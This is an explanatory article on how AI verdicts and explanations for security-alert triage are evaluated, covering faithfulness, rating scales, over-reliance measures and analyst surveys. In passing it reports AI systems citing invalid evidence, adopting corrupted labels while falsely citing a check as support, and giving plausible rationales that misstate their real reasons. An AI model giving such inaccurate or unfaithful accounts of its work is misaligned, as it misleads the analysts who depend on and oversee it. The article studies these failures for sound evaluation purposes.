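# How Security Analysts Evaluate AI Explanations: Ratings, Decisions and the Limits of Controlled Studies

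## Alerts, analysts and the explanations they are shown

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and handles alerts, which are automatic notices from monitoring tools that something may be malicious. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Increasingly, an AI system judges the alert before an analyst does. It gives a verdict, such as malicious or not malicious, and an explanation, meaning whatever it displays to support that verdict. In a survey of 444 practitioners by the training body SANS (2026), 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Researchers have asked analysts to rate such explanations and have tested whether people decide better with them than without. What these studies measure depends a good deal on the details of the work, so it helps to follow one alert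 through the process.

### One login alert, from detection to closure

If an accounts clerk in Leeds signs in to her work email at 09:02 and somebody signs in to the same account from Singapore at 09:40, security staff call the pattern impossible travel. Detection tools routinely look for it. *CORTEX* (2025), a design for AI triage agents, includes a rule for detecting two logins that are more than 500 miles apart and too close in time for one person to have travelled between the two places. Microsoft's software learns each user's normal places and devices, classifies both sign-ins as normal or suspicious, and suppresses the alert if both look normal.

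The clerk's alert passes the filter and reaches the SIEM (security information and event management system), the software that gathers logs from across the organisation and lets analysts search them. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, describe three tiers of analyst. Tier 1 triages alerts, making the first decision about whether each one is real, how serious it is and whether to escalate it. Tier 2 investigates the escalated alerts and connects them with other events. Tier 3 hunts for threats that no rule caught, does forensic work and refines the rules.

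For a login like this one, Elastic's *Microsoft 365 Portal Logins from Impossible Travel Locations* tells the analyst to check the IP addresses, review the account's recent activity and settings, and ask the user about travel or a VPN (a service that can make a connection appear to come from another country). Tier 1 closes the alert if the clerk's VPN routed her through Singapore, but escalates it if someone used the Singapore session to set up a rule forwarding her mail to an outside address. Tier 2 then disables the account, works out what the intruder read, and closes the case once the password is changed and the notes are written.

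None of this is difficult with enough time, but analysts usually don't have it. According to SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts. A vendor sponsored that paper, but the arithmetic is sound, and a typical SOC has between two and ten staff, according to Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*. Real attacks are also very rare. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite measurements from one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to true attacks. At that rate, 4,500 alerts a day would include a genuine one roughly every other day. An analyst who closed every alert would almost always be right, but the few mistakes would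 be serious because a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

### Two decisions that look like one

Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an AI system that triages alerts and displays a panel with a true-or-false-positive judgement, a confidence level, a written account of how the system reached that judgement, and a timeline of the investigation. Google says the agent has handled more than 5 million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

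The analyst reading that panel has to decide whether to close the alert, confirm it as a threat, or escalate it. The analyst also has to decide whether to accept the AI's verdict, reject it, or pass the case to someone more senior. One click often settles both decisions, and studies often record only the click. But what the analyst does with the alert doesn't always match what they think of the verdict. Suppose the verdict on the Leeds login is "malicious". The analyst may agree but still close the alert, because a colleague disabled the account twenty minutes ago while working on a related alert. Or the analyst may suspect a VPN and think the verdict is wrong, but escalate anyway because the clerk isn't answering the phone and the account can approve payments. A third analyst might close a "not malicious" alert because they had already spotted the VPN, which would look like trust in the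 AI even though they never read the verdict.

Local policy is another reason the two decisions differ. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, examined GUIDE, a public dataset of 707,108 real incidents from 5,340 organisations, each graded as a true positive, a benign positive or a false positive. Knowing the organisation alone removed 1.03 of the 1.50 bits of uncertainty about an incident's grade, and several large organisations gave every incident the same grade. A study that scores analysts against labels like these is partly measuring whether they know each organisation's grading policy.

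Products also determine which verdicts a person gets to judge. Microsoft's phishing agent resolves the alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the malicious ones open for an analyst. Microsoft says analysts can reclassify an incident and write down why the verdict was wrong, but someone has to open the closed case first. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that decided which alerts deserved an analyst's attention. The model removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence showed they were part of an attack. Even good explanations for those closures could help only if an analyst opened the closed alerts.

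### The same alert, explained five ways

The table gives invented explanations for the Leeds and Singapore login, all supporting the verdict "malicious".

| Form of explanation | What the analyst might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Baseline 0.10; unfamiliar device +0.40; new country +0.25; impossible travel +0.17; correct one-time code −0.06; final score 0.86 |
| Written rationale | "The account signed in from Leeds and Singapore within 38 minutes. The second session used an unknown device and created a forwarding rule, which suggests a stolen password." |
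| Confidence display | Malicious, 86% |
| Counterfactual | "Had the Singapore sign-in come from the clerk's registered laptop, the verdict would have been not malicious." |
| Cited log evidence | Links to both sign-in records, the device register and the log entry for the forwarding rule |

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the model's verdict. LIME, a common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the alert, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation. SHAP, which is based on game theory, adds the features in different orders, measures how much the score changes when each one is added, and averages those changes, so that the contributions and the baseline add up to the final score. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate both methods with a log line recording a failed login. LIME highlights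 "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin", while SHAP assigns numbers to much the same items and to the IP address, but neither output shows whether anybody got in.

A large language model (LLM) usually writes the rationale, either before or after it commits to a verdict. A confidence figure may be a classifier's raw score, a number that an LLM generated on request, or the result of an explicit calculation. The source matters because these figures all look alike on a screen. Liu and Wang's system uses an explicit calculation. It holds a probability for each candidate cause, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every query, and accepts a verdict only when the leading cause reaches 0.8 and some current observation supports it.

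A program produces a counterfactual by searching for a small change to the input that flips the verdict. An LLM can write a sentence in the same form without this search, but then there is no guarantee that the change it describes would flip the verdict.

Cited evidence comes from agents, which are LLMs that can query the logs and attach what they retrieve. Analysts can check this evidence, but in Liu and Wang's simulated environment, two larger models working without the system's guidance cited invalid evidence in 22% and 31% of their citations. A search that finds nothing is also awkward to cite. Tsegai and colleagues ran five agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts replayed from a recorded attack scenario. When an agent's searches returned no records and it dismissed the alert, it was right 937 times and wrong 211 times, although "No related activity found" would have been accurate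 every time.

### What accuracy leaves out

A model's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the ground truth, the answers researchers score them against. Accuracy does not measure the quality of explanations, so two systems that return the same verdict on every alert are equally accurate even if one gives sound reasons and the other gives nonsense.

The best measurements of how often correct verdicts come with wrong reasons are from a related task, finding flaws in source code. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested ten LLMs on 114 known vulnerabilities and their patched versions, and compared each model's stated cause with one that experts had verified. They found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause and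 described the flawed line as good practice, so a developer following its report would repair the wrong code.

The problem persists in newer models. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, found reasoning flaws as often in correct verdicts as in incorrect ones. They report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The problem looks milder in their breakdown of all responses from four models, where 19% to 34% contained claims that nobody could check against the supplied code and only one model often cited outside knowledge. The 30% from Lu and colleagues is probably the safer figure, though code review is not alert triage.

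Human analysts also often make the right decision without explaining it correctly. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts six cases from their own SOC and 30 minutes to judge and explain them. The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In one case, which involved developer traffic permitted by a firewall rule, eleven analysts classified the traffic correctly, but only one could explain why it was harmless.

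The reverse failure, a clear explanation for a wrong verdict, is harder to catch because nothing in the text looks wrong. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) includes a case in which GPT-5 flagged a scheduled task called "clear_logs" that ran a file named "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat". Its rationale was that the name implied deletion of security logs, and most analysts would probably accept this. The dataset's distributors had labelled the activity benign, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell without knowing the organisation. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), researchers corrupted some of the evidence given to LLMs. In 307 cases a model adopted the corrupted label even though it had been given a verification score that supported the true one, and 88% of the rationales in those cases wrongly cited that check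 as support for the corrupted label.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's verdict. An explanation can be true of the alert without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high.

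Suppose the model flagged the clerk's login mainly because it had learned from past incidents in which the victims nearly always worked in accounts. The rationale on the screen mentions the two cities, the unknown device and the forwarding rule. Its statements are correct and it reads well, but it is unfaithful because it omits the main reason for the flag. An analyst who accepts it makes the right decision about the clerk. But if the same model later fails to flag an engineer's stolen account, nothing in the earlier rationale could have warned the analyst. A rationale can also be faithful when the model's reasoning is bad, provided it reports that reasoning exactly.

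Nobody can look up what produced an LLM's verdict, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies may capture different aspects of it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a fairly intuitive one, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. For the login, a researcher would change only the clerk's department and see whether people who had read the rationale predicted the new verdict better than people who had not. LLMs' explanations of themselves did help on this test, which is encouraging about explanations on average but gives little assurance about the particular one an analyst is reading. Analysts can check a rationale against the logs but cannot see the model's workings, so a high rating from them is evidence that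 the rationale is plausible, and sometimes that it is correct, but cannot establish that it is faithful.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers worried about how to evaluate explanations long before LLMs reached the SOC. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three kinds of evaluation that later work still uses. Application-grounded evaluation tests whether explanations improve the results of real users doing real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that members of the public can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to differ. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and measures a proxy for quality, such as how few features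 an explanation contains.

The benchmarks by Tsegai and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues are functionally grounded, because no analyst uses their output to make a decision. An experiment in which students judge simplified alerts is human-grounded. Studies of working analysts handling live alerts are application-grounded. So are studies in which analysts spend half an hour on a few old cases, because Doshi-Velez and Kim include experts doing a shortened or partial task at this level. This makes the category broad for security work, since it covers both an analyst reviewing six cases in a quiet room and one handling several hundred on a night shift.

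They also ask for a baseline that is easy to overlook, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. Moosmann and colleagues' result of 22 out of 60 suggests that the human standard in a SOC may be lower than one would assume.

Application-grounded work is slow and specific to its setting, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reported that language researchers rarely did it. Such work is also scarce in security. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for alert screening and found that only a small subset had evidence from production or the field. Much of the research that involves people gives them no task, so it does not clearly fit the scheme. Moosmann and colleagues found 55 papers with user studies in their literature search, of which 34 used interviews, nine used questionnaires and seven ran field exercises.

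## How ratings and decisions are measured

Researchers can evaluate an explanation by asking analysts to rate it, or by recording the decisions analysts make when they can see it. Ratings are much easier to collect. An analyst can rate an explanation in under a minute, and researchers don't need to know whether the alert was a real attack. To score decisions, researchers do need to know that, and they need enough alerts for the AI to be wrong several times. Several experiments have tested whether good ratings reliably predict good decisions. If they did, researchers could save a lot of work by collecting only ratings.

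### What analysts rate

Most questionnaires cover some mix of clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness. Clarity is how easily the analyst can follow the explanation. Usefulness is how much it helps with the task. Trustworthiness is how much the analyst thinks they should rely on the explanation or the AI behind it. The items below are invented for the Leeds and Singapore login, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

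| Quality | Sample item | How a bad explanation could still earn a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | "I could follow why the AI called this login malicious." | It reads well but names the wrong cause. |
| Usefulness | "The explanation helped me decide what to do with this alert." | It talked the analyst into accepting a wrong verdict. |
| Trustworthiness | "I would act on this explanation without checking the logs." | The AI has been right all week, so the analyst barely read it. |

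Wording varies between studies. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked people after every decision to rate the explanation's usefulness from 1 to 7. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected separate five-point ratings of understanding, clarity and trust. A usefulness rating is the person's estimate of how much the explanation helped. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses "utility" for whether the explanation actually helped, for instance by making decisions more accurate.

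Trust ratings are the hardest to interpret because no score is good in itself. An average of 4.5 out of 5 might be about right for an AI whose verdicts are correct 95% of the time, but worrying for one that is correct 60% of the time. Trust calibration is how closely trust follows the AI's actual reliability, so researchers can measure it only by comparing ratings with the AI's record. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students triaged simulated alerts. The paper reports "trust calibration" scores between 54.2 and 77.9 out of 100 for four styles of explanation. These are ordinary trust scores from a questionnaire, converted to a 100-point range, so a higher number means more trust and could mean worse calibration.

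### Satisfaction, trust and workload scales

A single item is a noisy measure, so psychologists usually combine several into a scale. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed two scales that later researchers have used with security analysts and with the public. Its Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight items, each scored from 1 to 5. Respondents rate whether they understand the explanation of how the tool works, and whether it is satisfying, detailed enough and complete. They also rate whether it tells them how to use the tool, serves their goals, shows how accurate the tool is, and lets them judge when to trust the tool. A ninth item, about irrelevant details, confused many respondents in a trial and was left out of the final version, so the scale has no item on padding, a drawback when evaluating LLM text, which can easily be padded.

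The evidence for the scale is fairly thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a research meeting run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to judge the items, and most respondents considered most items essential or useful. People also answered the items consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.86). The researchers then had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference just short of statistical significance. Eight five-point items can only add up to 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale or a different scoring rule. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. The volunteers never rated an explanation that was fluent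 and complete but wrong, which would be much harder to catch.

The scale also doesn't fit alert triage well. Six of the eight items concern an explanation of how the tool works, but the explanation of the clerk's login covers only that login. An analyst might think it explains the alert fully but the model very poorly, and would have no way to record both opinions.

Hoffman and colleagues' Trust Scale also has eight items. Respondents rate how far they agree that they are confident in the tool, its outputs are predictable, it is reliable, they feel safe relying on it, it works quickly, they are wary of it, it does the task better than a novice, and they like using it. The reliability item includes the statement that they can count on the tool to be correct all the time. No alert classifier is always correct, so a well-informed analyst should disagree with this item, which lowers the score.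 Wariness presumably lowers the score too, even though it is reasonable to be wary of a tool that is wrong one time in five.

Hoffman and colleagues intended the Trust Scale for people with considerable experience using a tool. They also recommended measuring trust repeatedly, because it changes as people see the tool succeed and fail. A short experiment with one questionnaire at the end gives participants little experience with the tool and measures their trust only once.

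Several older trust-in-automation scales are still in use. Jian and colleagues' scale from 2000, one of the most popular, has items on the system's deceptiveness, dependability and integrity. It also includes "The system provides security", which analysts in a SOC could read as a description of the product's purpose. Madsen and Gregor's scale, from the same year, has a group of items on faith. One is about believing the system's advice without knowing for certain that it is correct, and strongly agreeing with that item is close to admitting over-reliance.

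Trust and distrust are not exact opposites either. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a trust-in-automation scale alongside the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and found a correlation of −0.6 between trust and distrust scores. If the two were exact opposites, the correlation would be −1. Some people must therefore have scored fairly high or fairly low on both, which a single combined score would hide.

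Trust scores are only weakly related to how explainable an AI system is. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.194, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. A researcher who compares two explanations by their trust scores is therefore looking for a small effect.

For workload, researchers often use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In Rajhans's study, the average workload was 37.5 out of 100 with a confidence display and 58.3 with counterfactual explanations. But participants also classified more alerts correctly with counterfactuals (78%) than with the confidence display (65%), and 42% of them said they glanced at the confidence display without inspecting it much. A low workload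 score alone does not show whether an explanation made checking easier or people did not check.

In a side-by-side comparison, an analyst sees two explanations of the same alert and picks one. This avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, and it can reveal small differences between explanations. But it doesn't show whether either explanation is good, and people usually choose before they have used either one. If the AI's verdict on the alert is wrong, analysts may pick the explanation that makes it sound more convincing.

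All of these methods need analysts who are willing to stop and answer. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) combined Hoffman and colleagues' two scales into a 16-item online questionnaire for 11 working analysts. The attempt almost completely failed because the analysts were doing live work and had to put an alert aside to answer.

### Counting decisions

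If analysts can accept, reject or escalate the AI's verdict, and the verdict can be correct or wrong, every alert falls into one of six groups. In an invented example, two equally skilled teams handle the same 100 alerts, one with explanations and one without. The AI's verdict is correct on 80 alerts and wrong on 20.

| | Accept | Reject | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, without explanations | 56 | 8 | 16 |
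| Correct verdicts, with explanations | 70 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong verdicts, without explanations | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong verdicts, with explanations | 11 | 5 | 4 |

For each team, *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of correct verdicts that analysts accept, reject and escalate, and *d*, *e* and *f* are the same numbers for wrong verdicts. The usual measures are simple fractions of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Without explanations | With explanations |
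|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on alerts not escalated | (a + e) / (a + b + d + e) | 61/74 = 82.4% | 75/90 = 83.3% |
| Over-reliance | d / (d + e + f) | 5/20 = 25% | 11/20 = 55% |
| Under-reliance | (b + c) / (a + b + c) | 24/80 = 30% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Escalation rate | (c + f) / (a + b + c + d + e + f) | 26/100 = 26% | 10/100 = 10% |

With explanations, escalations fell from 26 to 10, which senior analysts would welcome, but accepted errors rose from 5 to 11. Each team rejected five of the wrong verdicts, so the explanations did not help analysts spot mistakes. They made analysts more willing to accept the AI's verdicts, right or wrong, and six errors that would have reached a senior analyst were accepted instead. Reporting only accuracy would hide these effects, because accuracy barely changed.

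*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, but did not meaningfully change their overall accuracy. Much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. Explanations do not always have this effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing how often people overrode the AI when it was wrong. But the paper does not present this as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

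Researchers apply these formulas in different ways. If they leave escalated alerts out of the denominator, over-reliance in the example is 50% without explanations (5 out of 10) and 69% with them (11 out of 16). If they count only outright rejections as under-reliance, it falls from 10% to 5% instead of from 30% to 12.5%. Either choice is defensible, but readers can't compare two studies unless the researchers publish the six counts.

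Some study designs don't provide enough information to fill in the full table. Warren and colleagues let participants either use the AI's prediction or do more research. Choosing more research could mean that the participant thought the AI was wrong or merely wasn't sure. In a SOC, the first would mean rejecting the verdict and the second would mean escalating it. They sensibly added a follow-up question asking participants why they chose more research. The formula for accuracy also assumes that rejecting a wrong verdict leads to the right answer. This is true when the only choices are "malicious" and "not malicious", but Rajhans's participants chose between three labels, so they could reject one wrong label and pick another wrong one.

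### Decision reversals

None of these measures shows whether the AI changed an analyst's mind. For example, of the 11 wrong verdicts that analysts accepted with explanations, seven could have matched what the analysts already thought, and the other four could have changed their minds. To find out, researchers have to record each analyst's decision before and after they see the AI's output. The reversal rate is the number of alerts on which the decision changed, divided by the number of alerts with both decisions recorded.

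Rajhans reports that participants reversed their judgement on 23% of alerts when they saw a confidence display combined with a rationale. Rajhans calls these reversals "justified", but the study's definition includes any change after reading an explanation, so a high reversal rate can mean that analysts corrected mistakes or that they abandoned right answers.

Two more careful measures separate cases where only the AI was right from cases where only the person was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 10 measured relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance, 13 over-reliance and 16 plain accuracy,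 so there is no agreed set of measures yet.

Studies also define over-reliance differently. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) calculates it only from cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. That definition would exclude the seven analysts who already shared the AI's mistake.

Recording a first decision changes the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used this two-step procedure. They also list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improved people's reliance on AI, and one common form of it makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. An analyst using a commercial triage product normally sees the alert and the verdict together, so a two-step experiment probably makes over-reliance look rarer than it would be at work.

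### Putting costs on the errors

Whether the explanations in the worked example were worth having depends on what each outcome costs. Assume that senior analysts resolve every escalated case correctly, that an escalation costs 2 units of effort, and that a wrongful rejection costs 5. If an accepted error costs 50, the totals are:

- without explanations, 5 × 50 + 8 × 5 + 26 × 2 = 342
- with explanations, 11 × 50 + 4 × 5 + 10 × 2 = 590

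If an accepted error costs only 5 units, the total is 117 without explanations and 95 with them, so the ranking reverses. The totals are equal when an accepted error costs about 8.7 units, because the team with explanations spends 52 fewer units on rejections and escalations but accepts six more errors. The same experiment could therefore support using the explanations in one SOC but not in another, depending on how much an accepted error costs each.

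In practice, the harm from each type of error depends on whether the alert is malicious. Accepting a wrong "not malicious" verdict means missing an attack, while accepting a wrong "malicious" verdict might mean locking the clerk out of her email for an hour. Rejecting a correct "malicious" verdict also means missing an attack, so 5 units is far too low for that error. A study that weights errors by harm should count each type separately for malicious and harmless alerts.

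A triage tool can also build costs into what it shows analysts. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display that combines the AI's confidence with a recommendation based on the cost of each mistake. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being malicious. Closing it costs, on average, *p* times the cost of a missed attack, and escalating it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of an unnecessary investigation. Escalating is cheaper once *p* exceeds

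cost of an unnecessary investigation / (cost of an unnecessary investigation + cost of a missed attack).

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as escalating a harmless alert, the threshold for escalation is a 1/11 probability of an attack, or about 0.09. An alert that the AI rates as 88% likely to be harmless still has a 12% chance of being an attack, so it should go to a senior analyst. Most people who saw "not malicious, 88%" would probably close it, so a plain confidence display can mislead analysts even when the number is accurate.

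The threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate, so Chowdhury and Tanvir first calibrate them by adjusting the model's scores so that, for example, about 12% of alerts with a score of 0.12 are malicious. The display also shows the analyst when a prediction is uncertain.

One study tested a recommended threshold for escalating alerts on a public set of network records, with fixed rules in place of analysts. One rule escalated alerts with raw scores of at least 0.7, to imitate an analyst who acts only on high confidence, and another followed the recommended threshold of 0.09. The recommended threshold led to far fewer missed attacks and a much lower total cost. But this result mostly follows from the assumption that missed attacks cost ten times as much as unnecessary investigations, which makes a threshold of 0.09 almost certain to outperform 0.7. An extra safety rule escalated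 alerts with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 even if they fell below the threshold, but it can't have had any effect because all of those alerts were already well above 0.09. The derivation is sound and the display seems worth trying, but the simulation provides no evidence about whether analysts would follow the recommendation, or how they would react when most of the escalated alerts turned out to be harmless.

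### The case against relying on ratings

The argument against using ratings in place of decisions is that people rate an explanation without knowing whether the verdict is right. Fluent writing and familiar technical terms impress them, but these can accompany a wrong verdict as easily as a right one. A more impressive explanation may therefore lead people to accept more right and wrong verdicts alike, so ratings would go up while more errors got through. In the worked example, the analysts with explanations might well have rated them highly for clarity and usefulness, since those analysts settled 16 more alerts without asking anyone.

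Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was correct 75% of the time suggested an answer with one of two types of explanation. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, while inductive ones showed four other meals it had classed as similar. The 65 participants who received explanations saw both types.

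Participants preferred the deductive explanations by 63% to 37% and gave them higher trust ratings, 3.68 against 3.44 out of 5. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with deductive explanations and 63% of the time with inductive ones. Choosing by the ratings would therefore have favored the type with which participants missed more of the AI's errors. When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with both types.

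The ratings also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict what the AI would decide, and this time 62% preferred the inductive explanations. When 11 other people made the original decisions while thinking aloud, eight also preferred the inductive explanations. The researchers suspect that talking through each decision made people pay closer attention. If so, a study that has analysts discuss an explanation in detail before rating it may collect opinions they wouldn't hold during a busy shift.

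In these experiments, people who saw either type of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its answer, and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%). The ratings correctly indicated that explanations were worth having, but incorrectly indicated which type was better at exposing mistakes.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest recent test, and it concerns preferences. In the study, 126 people answered 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions with the help of plans written by LLMs. For each question, participants compared two plans, chose the one they thought would help them more, and then received one of the two at random. This makes the test convincing because the researchers could see how well people did with plans they had turned down. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan, and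 measured helpfulness from speed and accuracy using a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill.

People's preferences predicted which plan was more helpful less than 63% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. Differences in personal taste don't explain why preferences were often wrong, since people did about equally well with plans they had preferred and plans they had not. They tended to favour plans that were short and repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted success.

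The participants judged plans rather than explanations of verdicts, and they gave their preferences before using the plans, whereas many explanation studies collect ratings afterwards. The result applies most directly to studies in which analysts compare two written rationales without having to act on either.

Warren and colleagues tested AI explanations with 208 members of the public who were checking factual claims. Participants who saw a written justification of the AI's verdict rated it more useful than a restatement of the verdict, at 5.12 against 4.70 out of 7. Yet the explanations had no detectable effect on how often people used the AI's prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Nearly everyone also opened the underlying evidence documents, so the explanations may have added little.

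Cohen and colleagues' results are more mixed. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in three steps. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed flat when they saw the answer and rose after the explanation. In a further experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Students who saw explanations from an LLM gave the highest ratings and were also the most accurate, at 72.5% compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also corrected more of the AI's errors, 47.5% compared with 27.5%.

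Alert triage is probably closer to the logic questions than to the puzzles, since analysts can check a written rationale against written evidence. That is some reason to expect ratings and decisions to agree more often in a SOC than they did with photographs of food. But a researcher can't know in advance whether they will agree for a particular explanation. Finding out requires measuring decisions, and the researcher then no longer needs ratings as a substitute.

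### What ratings are still good for

Defenders of ratings can accept all of this and reply that decisions alone don't reveal why an explanation failed. Suppose two explanations leave accuracy unchanged, one because analysts couldn't understand it and the other because they understood it but already knew everything in it. Nobody could tell from the six counts which explanation to rewrite and which to remove. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, some participants who saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty described them as contradictory and confusing, which suggests a specific fault to fix.

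Ratings also partly reflect whether the AI was right. Warren and colleagues' participants rated the usefulness of explanations at 5.30 on average when the AI was correct and 4.56 when it was wrong. The gap is too small to identify individual errors, but it means participants were not responding to style alone.

Another argument for ratings is that they predict whether people will use a tool, and an explanation that analysts ignore can't help them. Warren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in the AI and how often they followed it. This figure should be treated with caution because the paper also reports negative correlations within each of the three groups of participants. Those are hard to reconcile with a positive overall correlation, since the groups did not differ in trust or in how often they followed the AI. The discrepancy may be a sign error.

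Srinivasan and Thomason provide better evidence. They had doctors diagnose 30 cases each with a simulated AI. For each case, the doctors gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings clearly predicted what the doctors did next. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher. Security analysts may follow a different pattern, since they often don't learn whether a closed alert was harmless.

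Ratings still don't measure quality, because higher trust went with more acceptance of both good and bad advice. Explanations also increased acceptance of both in the worked example. A trust rating can help a SOC predict how often analysts will accept verdicts, but the SOC needs ground truth to learn whether they accept the right ones.

Trust ratings collected during a task can also be used to decide what the AI shows. Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI offer supporting explanations when a person's trust was low and arguments against its own answer when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. They also tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead of asking for ratings, but the estimates were not accurate enough to identify when trust was too high or too low.

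## What analysts say in surveys and interviews

Researchers use surveys and interviews to ask analysts what they want from an explanation and why they distrust or abandon their tools. The most detailed study of this kind appeared in two versions. In *Survey Perspective*, Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025) reported an online survey of security staff. The fuller version, *Too Much to Trust?*, reports 248 survey responses and adds interviews with 24 analysts (nine Tier 1, eleven Tier 2 and four Tier 3). The researchers recruited the interviewees partly through referrals and paid them with gift cards.

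The survey took 15 to 20 minutes and included screenshots of two mock dashboards, with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. Respondents indicated which formats they found most actionable or trustworthy. In some interviews, the researchers also showed analysts explanations that a GPT model had written for realistic alerts, such as one about a phishing link, and asked how clear, useful and credible the explanations were. Rastogi and colleagues don't publish these judgements separately, and they don't report how many analysts saw the explanations or whether any of them were wrong.

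The survey also has problems, and it is weaker evidence than the interviews. Some of the 236 responses behind the first version were AI-generated. Graduate researchers reviewed the responses and kept only those they judged to be human, but neither version gives the number they rejected. The results also lack percentages, so a reader can't tell whether 55% or 95% of respondents shared a preference.

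### Next steps before model internals

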